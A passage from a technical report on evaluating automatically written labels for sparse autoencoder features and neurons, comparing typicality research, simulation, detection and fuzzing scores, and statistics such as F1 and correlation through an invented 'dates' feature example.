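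Suppose the feature also has an activation of 2.1 on "John 3:16". It then fires on a Bible verse but not on "last Tuesday", which many people would call a date. The correlation is still 0.77, because the verse isn't one of the six expressions. Adding the verse to the list doesn't help, because it ranks last of the seven in typicality and sixth in activation, which raises $\rho$ to 0.79. The correlation would fall sharply, to 0.11, only if the feature fired more strongly on the verse than on every date.

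A feature can rank the dates by typicality just as people do and still fire on 45 of the 50 verse numbers in the invented collection. Category membership therefore needs a separate test, which the label's purity and sensitivity already provide.

The correlation for the six expressions is lower partly because the feature follows the rule adopted for this label. Under that rule, "03/21" on a bank card is a date because it combines a month and a year in numerals, and "last Tuesday" is not. The feature matches the rule on both, but the raters went by how much each expression seemed like a date, and these two expressions account for 5 of the 8 points of squared difference.

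### Typicality and membership

In a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they knew that an integer is either odd or it isn't. Graded ratings therefore don't show that a concept is itself graded. A feature that fired equally on all odd numbers would represent the concept perfectly, but its activations wouldn't correlate with these ratings.

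*A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* argues that earlier studies confused typicality with category membership, and describes an experiment in which people rated both for the same items. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, 42 adults judged 293 animals and artifacts. They were more likely to give all-or-nothing answers about membership than about typicality for animals, but not for artifacts. A graded feature may therefore match a label like "furniture" better than one like "birds". "Dates" is all-or-nothing here because the researcher wrote a rule that makes it so.

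Items can also rank differently on typicality than on membership. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, found that looking like a member tends to raise an item's typicality, while having the right underlying nature has more effect on its membership. Unfamiliar items also departed from the usual relation between the two. "31 February 2021" is a useful test because it looks exactly like a date, but there is no such day. If the feature fires on it as strongly as on "28 February 2021", the feature responds to the form of a date, and the label should probably mention form.

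The yes-or-no answers are not completely stable either. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) found in *Natural categories* that people departed from the most common answer about an item's membership, and contradicted their own earlier answers, mostly when the item was of intermediate typicality. Raters will therefore give unreliable answers about borderline expressions such as "last Tuesday" unless they have a written rule. If they don't, it helps to ask them twice and report the results for the unstable expressions separately, because a feature can't match answers that change from one week to the next.

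People also judge typicality differently for different kinds of categories. *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure in categories* (Barsalou, 1985) compared ordinary categories, such as birds, with goal-based categories, such as foods to eat on a diet. Similarity to the average member predicted typicality only in the ordinary categories. Closeness to an ideal predicted it in both, as did how often people thought they encountered the item as a member of the category. The ideal diet food, for example, has no calories, although the average one has some.

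Some labels that matter for safety may work like the diet foods. The best example of a "harmful request" is perhaps an extremely harmful one, which is far from the average. A feature that fires most strongly on extreme requests would then agree with the typicality ratings, but one that fires most strongly on average requests would not. For such labels, the researcher could also collect ratings of how harmful each request is, and check whether the activations follow those or the typicality ratings more closely.

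Barsalou also reported, in a 1987 review, that typicality changes with context and point of view, and that two people's rankings of the same category correlated at only about 0.5 on average. If pairs of raters correlate at 0.5, the average of 30 raters has a reliability of about 0.97, so the correction above would hardly change $\rho$. But the average may describe few of the individual raters well, so the researcher should calculate $\rho$ for individual raters as well as for the average. Raters should also see the kind of text in which the feature will be used, because people thinking of contracts would probably rank date expressions differently from people thinking of text messages.

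### Typical examples in generated test texts

Typicality also affects tests that don't use typicality ratings. People who have just read a category's name think of more typical members, so raters should name a feature before they see its label. Rissman and Lupyan found this effect with several measures, including typicality ratings and how accurately the category's name could be guessed from the answers. The effect varied by category and was larger for appetizers than for animals.

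A language model asked to write test texts for the label "dates" probably does something similar, since it learned from what people write. It would produce many texts with "March 14, 2021" and few with "03/21". Suppose that half of the 200 dates in the invented collection are typical, and that the feature fires on 80 of the 100 typical dates and 40 of the 100 others. Its sensitivity is 120/200, or 0.60. If 90% of the generated dates are typical, the same feature will appear to have a sensitivity of $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.76$.

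The researcher can reduce this bias by giving the language model the full rule instead of the label, along with a list of formats to cover. Reporting sensitivity separately for typical and atypical members is also more informative. Here the two figures would be 0.80 and 0.40, so anyone looking for expiry dates on bank cards would know not to rely on the feature.

### Evidence from networks

Several studies have compared typicality with quantities computed by a network, but most used many quantities at once. For example, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) used 49 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices among pictures of objects. It represented each object by its weights on these dimensions and measured how similar the weights were to the average for the object's category. Across nine categories, this similarity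 had a median correlation of 0.55 with published typicality norms. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons and −0.14 for animals, and was statistically significant in five of the nine categories.

*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the dimensions reflected typicality judgements. This gives some support to the idea that a labelled dimension can measure how well something fits a concept. But these dimensions were derived from human judgements, so it is not very surprising that they agree with other human judgements. There is less reason to expect such agreement from a language model's features, which are not derived that way.

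Vemuri and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 27 categories. They measured a member's typicality by how many people named it within 30 seconds, which also depends on how common the word is. For each model, they calculated how close a member's representation was to the average for its category. The best language model, MiniLM, had a mean correlation of 0.43 with human typicality, and the best image model had 0.15. Combining MiniLM with AlexNet, an image model from 2012, raised the correlation to 0.50, although adding a second predictor to a fitted model can't make the fit worse. GloVe, a much older method that gives every word a fixed list of numbers, scored 0.42, so newer designs had brought little improvement. All of these models are now old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

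In August 2026, Bolik and colleagues extended the comparison to sparse autoencoder features. They ran models from the Gemma 3, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families on sentences such as "This is a robin" and listed the features active on the last word. They did the same for the category name, "bird", and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the features matched human concepts, "robin" should overlap with "bird" more than "penguin" does. For most categories, the correlations between overlap and human typicality ratings varied around zero. The models' full activations matched the ratings no better, and the overlap agreed more with similarity inside the model than with the ratings.

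This result is weak evidence about whether any one feature follows typicality. The lists record only whether a feature is active, so a bird feature with an activation of 9 on "robin" and 4 on "penguin" would count the same for both. A single feature also barely changes the overlap. If two words each have 100 active features and share 30, the overlap is 30/170, or 0.176. If they share the bird feature as well, the overlap rises only to 31/169, or 0.183. Differences among the other features, such as those for word length or spelling, could easily hide a change that small.

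The study is better evidence against reading the labels of all the active features as a description of what the model represents. An exploratory test used Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released with automatically written labels. The researchers ran 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal" through a small Gemma model and collected the labels of the five most active features on each animal's name, 555 labels in all. They searched each label for words about animals in general, the animal's class or the animal itself, and found none in 461 of them (83%).

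The text matching was crude. As the testers acknowledge, it would reject "equine" as a label for a feature active on "horse", and a label about seafood dishes may be reasonable for the name of a fish. They also used only the model's last layer, where many features probably have more to do with predicting the next word than with the current one. And a feature may be active on "dog" because the word is a singular noun near the start of a sentence, in which case a label about grammar would be correct. The 83% is therefore not an error rate for the labels. Checking whether a label is wrong would require looking at when its feature is active across many texts.

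Comparing the activations of a single feature labelled "birds" with typicality ratings would take little work, because Rosch's norms already cover 50 to 60 birds and the model only has to process each name in a few sentences. Bats, butterflies and aeroplanes could serve as the non-members. If the feature fired more strongly on robins than on penguins and did not fire on bats, both the typicality and membership results would support the label. If it fired equally on robins and penguins but not on bats, "birds" would still be a good label for a yes-or-no detector.

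## Scoring a label with a language model

Naming tasks and typicality ratings take dozens of people per feature, so they are impractical for the millions of features in a large dictionary. For most labels, the only check is a score from a language model. A judge model is given the label and predicts where the feature will fire, and the label scores well if the predictions match the real activations. How much a high score means depends on what the judge predicts and which texts it is given.

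### Simulation scoring

The oldest of these methods is simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

1. Show the judge the label and a text, without the activations.
2. Have the judge predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token, where 0 means that the feature is silent and 10 that it fires at full strength.
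3. Do this for every text in the test, pool all the tokens, and correlate the predictions with the real activations.

The score is therefore

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $a_{st}$ is the real activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted one, and the bars are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The judge doesn't need to know the feature's real range, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

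Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), they ran the model on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation for each neuron. GPT-4 wrote the label and later also acted as the judge.

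Most labels scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers and labels that tended to be too broad. Labels written by people scored better than GPT-4's, but still low. OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and describes most of them as not very interesting.

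The neurons themselves were probably a large part of the reason for the low scores. Neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, and that those averaged 0.718. Better prompts helped much less. When Lee and colleagues simplified how they showed activations to the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.10 to 0.12 with GPT-3.5 and hardly changed with GPT-4.

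Most features fire too rarely to test on random text alone, so Bills and colleagues combined five top-activating excerpts with five random ones. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

### What ten texts miss

In the invented collection, the label "dates" makes a wrong prediction for 140 of the 10,000 snippets. The feature fires on 45 snippets with verse numbers and 15 with other numerals, and it is silent on 80 with dates. Assume that the five top-activating snippets all contain dates. The chance that five random snippets include none of the 140 counterexamples is

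$$(1 - 0.014)^5 \approx 0.93$$

So in 93% of such tests, nothing shown to the judge could count against the label. The researcher would need about 665 random snippets to have a 95% chance of including at least one verse number that makes the feature fire.

Even when a counterexample turns up, it may not lower the score much. In an invented example, each snippet has 64 tokens, and the feature has an activation of 8 on two tokens in each of the top five snippets. The judge predicts 10 on those tokens and 0 everywhere else, so the label "dates" scores 1. If one random snippet contains a verse number, with an activation of 4 on two tokens, the score falls only to 0.98. If that snippet instead contains a two-token date, where the judge predicts 10 but the feature does not activate, the score falls to 0.91. The label still scores well above 0.8 in both cases because the ten strong activations largely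 determine the correlation.

Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about a neuron that fires only on "2000" and is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless one of the five random excerpts mentions 2001.

Mixing top and random excerpts also rewards a judge for identifying the top excerpts, even if it can't identify the tokens that matter. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that GPT-4's predictions for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons had an average score of 0.160. A rule that ignored the labels and predicted 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every other token scored 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones, but a label that gives only their general topic could help a judge identify them and raise the score similarly.

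### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scoring

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two scores that need less compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where they argue that a label should work as a classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero on nearly every token, so predicting whether it fires accounts for most of the variation in its activations.

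In detection, the prompt contains the label and five texts in random order. The judge returns 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. Given the label "dates", it should return 1 for a passage with "14 March" and 0 for a recipe. The texts that activate the feature come from each tenth of its activation range, and the texts that don't activate it are chosen at random.

Fuzzing uses almost the same prompt, but some tokens in each text have marks around them, and the judge has to say whether every marked token fits the label. In firing texts, the marks are on tokens where the feature fires. In silent texts, they are on random tokens. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a test with ten texts from each of ten activation bands and 100 silent texts. The score is the balanced accuracy:

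$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing texts the judge accepts}}{\text{firing texts}} + \frac{\text{silent texts the judge rejects}}{\text{silent texts}}\right)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI's original version also marked wrong tokens in texts where the feature fires, which better tests whether the label picks out the right tokens and not just the right kind of text.

Embedding scoring uses a small embedding model instead of a judge. The model encodes the label as a search query and measures its similarity to each text. The score is the probability that a random text that activates the feature is more similar to the label than a random text that doesn't.

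Paulo and colleagues compared the costs of the scores, using 100 texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for all but the embedding score. They also compared the scores with each other on 800 labels. For 81 labels, they compared the scores with people's ratings of how well each label described particular texts.

| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
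|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The value on each token | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether the text fits | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Similarity of label and text | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The figure for simulation assumes access to the judge's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Without them, the judge has to write out a prediction for every token, and the cost rises to $18,700.

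Detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.73, so the two methods mostly agree, but their disagreements can be useful. One feature's label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because marked words such as "is" clearly fit the label. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because almost any sentence contains such a verb. Another feature, labelled as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a web address but couldn't predict which part of it would activate the feature. If the label "dates" scored high on fuzzing but low on simulation, the researcher should check whether the feature fires only on the day or only on the month.

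Sampling from the whole activation range can also expose a label that is too narrow. For one feature, an explainer that saw only the top examples wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. An explainer that saw examples from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its label scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced the better label, which was about food and scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. Neither way of choosing examples is always better, so it makes sense to write a label from each and keep the one that scores higher on new texts.

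### Which claims the scores support

If the judge applies the label correctly, the first half of the detection score is the label's purity, measured on firing texts sampled evenly across activation levels. The second half is the share of silent texts that the label doesn't fit. If the silent texts are chosen at random, that share is close to 1 for any fairly specific label. The table shows the results for the invented collection.

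| Label | Purity (invented) | Sensitivity (invented) | Detection, random silent snippets (invented) | Detection, silent snippets with a numeral (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Dates or verse numbers | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Numerals | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

When the silent snippets are chosen at random, the label "numerals" scores higher than "dates", even though the feature is silent on 91% of the snippets that contain a numeral. If only silent snippets with a numeral are used, "numerals" scores no better than chance and the labels rank in a sensible order. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness of random texts and gives the example of the label "stop" for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

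Harder silent texts catch labels that are far too broad, but they still don't measure sensitivity well. If the invented collection had none of the 80 silent dates, the sensitivity of "dates" would be 1 instead of 0.60. Its detection score with random silent snippets would rise only from 0.829 to 0.833. In principle, a researcher can work out sensitivity from the judge's answers. If the feature fires on a share $f$ of all texts, the label's purity is $u$, and the label fits a share $q$ of the silent texts, then

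$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f u}{f u + (1-f)\,q}$$

In the example, $f = 0.018$, $u = 0.667$ and $q = 80/9{,}820$, which gives 0.60. But a sample of 100 random silent snippets contains 0.8 dates on average. The estimate is 1 if the sample contains none and 0.38 if it contains two. A much larger sample, or texts chosen because the label fits them, would give a usable estimate.

Detection and fuzzing can support the claim that the feature fires only on dates, if the texts it fires on cover all activation levels. Simulation on top-activating and random texts supports that claim only for the strongest activations. An embedding score is weaker evidence, since a label can resemble a text's topic without describing what the feature responds to. As researchers usually compute them, none of these scores gives much support to the claim that the feature fires on all dates.

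The scores are also weak evidence of whether the label "dates" fits another feature just as well, because each test covers a single feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of detection that helps a little. It tests labels on up to 50 firing texts from four activation bands, 50 random silent texts, and up to 50 silent texts on which a feature with a similar direction fires. A label that fits both features will do badly on the last group. The test texts and the texts used to write the labels come from different articles, and two models each judge the labels that the other wrote.

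All four scores concern only what makes the feature fire. Testing whether the model uses the feature when it deals with dates requires interventions.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

A judge could also score well by using clues unrelated to the label. Chen looked at Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 features of a GPT-2 small autoencoder. The firing texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. The marks in silent texts were almost never in that position. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

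Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in silent texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, regardless of their positions.

The judges showed little sign of using the position clue. In the sample Chen checked, the clue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 texts per judge, and the judges mostly answered those correctly. Paulo and colleagues also scored random labels, which had a median of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.75 for real labels. If the judges had relied on clues in the texts, random labels should have scored well too. A fuzzing score of 0.84 means little unless the researcher knows what a wrong label would score on the same texts.

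Chen also ran simulation scoring on 49 of the autoencoder's features, using ordinary passages cut at random positions. With Jev, a commercial model, as the judge, the real labels scored 0.331 and labels shuffled between features scored 0.013. The gap shows that the real labels contain information about the features, even though 0.331 looks low.

### Testing labels that scored well

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels, a random sample of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To measure each label's sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence, then recorded how often the neuron fired. To measure its purity, they searched a large collection of text for passages where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by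 hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

These tests produced the averages already given, a sensitivity of 0.64 and a purity of 0.50. Huang and colleagues combined the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{purity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The labels had an average F1 of 0.56. One neuron labelled as firing on four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and also fired in a sentence about making a website more attractive. The invented date feature would have a similar F1 of 0.63, although its simulation score would usually be close to 1.

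Random labels had an F1 of zero, so the GPT-4 labels were much better than random. But among these labels, which all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate label. Simulation scores may still be informative over their full range, since a correlation is usually weaker when one of the variables covers only a narrow range.

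The test also set a strict standard for purity, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, and GPT-2's neurons often have small positive activations. OpenAI had claimed only that these labels described top-activating behaviour, which is compatible with low purity at weaker activations. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive much more often, so we shouldn't assume the 0.50 applies to them.

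Later results for such features are better but show the same gap. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for autoencoder features scored well above labels for neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between automatic interpretability scores and sensitivity across 2,061 features of a Gemma 2 autoencoder.

Tian and colleagues found that 6% of high-scoring features failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. This figure probably understates the problem for labels, because they wrote the texts from each feature's examples and not from its label. EleutherAI tested labels more directly by having a language model write ten texts from each of 300 labels for GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the texts activated the feature, although some of these failures may be due to the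 model that wrote the texts.

### Why these scores are still useful

The main reason to score labels automatically is that no other method covers a whole dictionary. At 20 seconds per text, a person would need about 28 working years to read 100 texts for each of 100,000 features. Detection scoring covers the same number of texts for $588. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, researchers can score several labels for each feature and keep the best one, or test whether a new explainer prompt improves labels in general. The low price also allowed Paulo and colleagues to compare ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features.

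A researcher can also repeat an automatic test exactly, or change one part at a time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for autoencoder features from two models. Detection was the most stable score overall and fuzzing was unreliable, but even the detection scores of individual features changed a great deal with a new random draw of texts. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another hardly more than chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, so a single run is better evidence about a large group of features than about any one label.

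That suggests using the scores to decide which features to examine more closely. A researcher who needs a date feature can run detection on every feature whose label mentions dates, then test the few best candidates on near misses and on texts chosen to fit the label. Features with low scores may also be worth checking. When Tian and colleagues read examples from features with high sensitivity but low automatic scores, most of the features seemed interpretable, and the low scores appeared to be noise in the test.

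## Choosing the statistic, the baselines and the number of runs

A close test of one label produces counts of the texts the feature fires on, the texts the label fits, and the texts that meet both conditions. The researcher then turns these counts into a statistic, and the choice of statistic can change which label scores best. The result also needs a baseline, and repeating the test with other texts should give roughly the same answer.

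### Which label each statistic prefers

The table below scores four labels on the invented collection of 10,000 snippets, where the feature fires on 180. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of snippets where the feature fires and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Accuracy is the share of all snippets on which the label correctly predicts whether the feature fires. Balanced accuracy, which detection and fuzzing use, is the average of purity and the share of silent snippets that the label doesn't fit. The correlation is between whether the feature fires and whether the label fits, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

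| Statistic (all figures invented) | Dates | Dates or verse numbers | Numerals | Verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 0.986 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

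The broadest label, "numerals", ranks first on purity, and the narrowest, "verse numbers", ranks first on sensitivity. The best of the four labels, "dates or verse numbers", ranks first on the other five statistics.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are less reliable for the rest of the ranking. Accuracy gives "dates" and "verse numbers" the same score, because each label makes 140 mistakes. A label that fits none of the invented snippets, such as "Icelandic recipes", would have an accuracy of 0.982 because the feature is inactive on 9,820 of them. Balanced accuracy again ranks "numerals" above "dates".

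F1 and IoU never disagree about which of two labels is better, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove, because one is a rising function of the other:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

Even F1 can misrank labels if the test set doesn't contain firing and silent snippets in their natural proportions. Suppose the researcher tests the labels on the 180 invented firing snippets and 180 random silent ones. F1 is then 0.80 for "dates", 0.95 for "dates or verse numbers" and 0.92 for "numerals", so "numerals", which is far too broad, now beats "dates". Weighting the silent snippets to their natural frequency restores the original ranking.

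### Testing the statistics

Researchers have used many statistics to score labels, often without explaining the choice. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 earlier evaluations into one framework. Each evaluation compares two lists with one entry per item (a text, token or pixel). One list records how active the unit was on each item, and the other records how well the label fits it. The evaluations differ in the statistic that compares the lists, who or what supplies the second list, the size of the items, and the collection the items come from. Researchers can therefore change the statistic while keeping everything else the same.

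They then tested 18 statistics in two ways, each starting from the correct label for a unit:

- The missing labels test deletes a random half of the places where the label fits, which makes the label too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds random places until the label fits twice as many, which makes it too broad.

The damaged label is worse in both cases, so its score should fall. A statistic passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

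| Result | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Often missed labels that were too narrow | Sensitivity, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Often missed labels that were too broad | Purity, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top and random texts |
| Often missed both | Accuracy, rank correlation |
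| Unclear | Inverse AUPRC, a measure of mutual information |

AUC is the probability that the label fits a random firing text better than a random silent one. Inverse AUC is the probability that the unit is more active on a random text the label fits than on a random text it doesn't fit. AUPRC summarises purity and sensitivity over every possible cutoff for how well the label fits a text.

The statistics that fail include those used in detection, fuzzing and the best-known version of simulation scoring. PRISM uses inverse AUC, which tolerates labels that are too narrow. This suits PRISM because it labels each cluster of examples separately, but the score can't show that a single label covers the whole feature.

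Deleting labels at random is artificial, because a real label, such as "dates in March", is more likely to be too narrow in a systematic way. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Mostly the same statistics passed and failed.

Rank correlation fails on whole collections because nearly all texts tie at zero. This problem doesn't apply to the comparison with typicality ratings, where the researcher chooses a few dozen expressions and expects most of them to activate the feature.

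Purity remains popular partly because measuring it only requires reading texts on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used a statistic passing both tests.

Researchers often compare texts written from a label with random texts and assume that the label fits none of the random ones, although some will contain the concept by chance. In the invented collection, 2% of random snippets contain a date. These dates barely affect inverse AUC, but for the same reason it also changes little when a label is too narrow. Researchers can address this by measuring sensitivity on the written texts and purity on existing text, then combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did. Alternatively, they can have the judge read the random texts too.

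### Why rare features defeat accuracy and AUC

Most of the failures occur because a typical feature is inactive on almost all texts. Suppose a feature fires on a share $\gamma$ of texts and its label is exactly right. We then make the label too broad by adding an equal number of random texts on which the feature is inactive.

The label is wrong about the added texts, which make up a share $\gamma$ of the collection, so accuracy falls from 1 to $1-\gamma$. Purity stays at 1, but the label now fits $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the silent texts, so balanced accuracy falls by half that fraction. Sensitivity falls to 1/2, so F1 falls to 2/3 regardless of how rare the feature is.

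| How often the feature fires | Fall in accuracy | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of texts | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1.8% of texts, as in the invented example | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 0.005% of tokens, as for GPT-2 feature 475 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.33 |

AUC has the same weakness. It equals balanced accuracy when the judge gives only yes-or-no answers. For a feature as rare as feature 475, both statistics would give almost the same score to the right label and to a label that covers twice as many tokens. Occasional mistakes by the judge would easily hide the difference.

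### Choosing among the statistics that pass

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the statistics on units whose correct label they knew, mostly neurons in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently correct pairings scored above incorrect ones. A perfect statistic would get 1, and one that assigned scores at random would get about 0.

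Correlation had the highest average score (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). When computed on top-activating and random texts, correlation scored only 0.66. The researchers point out that features inside a network may behave differently from neurons in the last layer, so small differences in this ranking mean little.

Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, the result for cosine similarity on this test fell below 0.05, while the results for the other statistics did not change. Correlation avoids the problem because it is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average. An SAE feature's average activation is already close to zero, so the two statistics should give similar results for it.

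The researchers suspect that correlation does better than F1 because it uses the strength of each activation, but this also makes weak activations count for less. Suppose the invented feature has an activation of 8 on the dates that activate it, 4 on verse numbers and 2 on other numerals. The correlation is 0.73 for "dates" and 0.78 for "dates or verse numbers", a smaller gap than when every firing counted equally. If the activation on verse numbers were only 2, "dates" would have the higher correlation, 0.76 to 0.74, even though the feature still fires on 90% of the verses.

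The choice of statistic should therefore depend on how the feature will be used. A researcher who works with the exact activation can reasonably use correlation. If people will treat the feature as a yes-or-no signal, a weak false alarm is as bad as a strong one, so F1 or IoU is more suitable.

### Reporting a profile

A single score doesn't show why a label did poorly. In the invented example, the label "dates" has an F1 of 0.63. The F1 would be the same if the feature fired only on dates but missed more than half of them (purity 1, sensitivity 0.46), or if it fired on every date but more than half of its activations were on other text (purity 0.46, sensitivity 1).

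FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, gives each label four separate scores:

- Clarity compares the feature's activation on texts written from the label with its activation on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness asks whether the feature is more active on existing texts that fit the label than on those that don't.
- Purity measures how far the strongest activations belong only to the labelled concept.
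- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's value moves the model's output towards the concept.

The pattern of scores helps the researcher find what is wrong with a label. For a feature labeled "dates", high clarity and low responsiveness may mean that the feature responds to the stereotyped dates a language model writes but to few of the dates people use. If clarity and responsiveness are high but purity is low, the feature also responds to something other than dates, and the researcher should look for that other meaning. A low faithfulness score is not evidence against the label as a description of what activates the feature.

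FADE uses "purity" to mean average precision, whereas this report uses it to mean a simple fraction. A judge decides which texts fit the label, and FADE ranks the texts by activation. For each text that fits, it calculates the share of texts at least that active that also fit, then averages these shares. Dates that fail to activate the feature lower this average. In the invented example, FADE's measure is about 0.58 for "dates" if each activation band is treated as a tie, while the ordinary purity is 0.67. Because the two measures can differ, anyone who publishes a "purity" should state the formula.

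### What a wrong label would score

The simplest baseline is a label that carries no information. In the full invented collection, a label that fitted 200 random snippets would match about four of the feature's firings and have an F1 of 0.02. The label "text", which fits every snippet, would have an F1 of 0.04. The F1 of 0.63 for "dates" is far above both.

These baselines change with the mix of texts. If half the test texts activate the feature, the label "text" has perfect purity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A real label with an F1 of 0.63 would score lower there than "text", which amounts to no description. The researcher should therefore calculate the baseline on the same texts used to score the label.

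Shuffled labels are a stricter check because they have the same style and length as the real label. The researcher takes the labels of, say, 20 other features and scores each one on this feature's test texts. As with PRISM, if the real label was the best of five attempts, each baseline should be the best of five too. Publishing the whole range of shuffled scores helps, since a few of the shuffled labels may fit the feature by accident.

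### True labels for features the model didn't learn

A label can beat all of these baselines and still reveal little about what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. One kind of copy kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input), and the other two kinds had random embeddings as well. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

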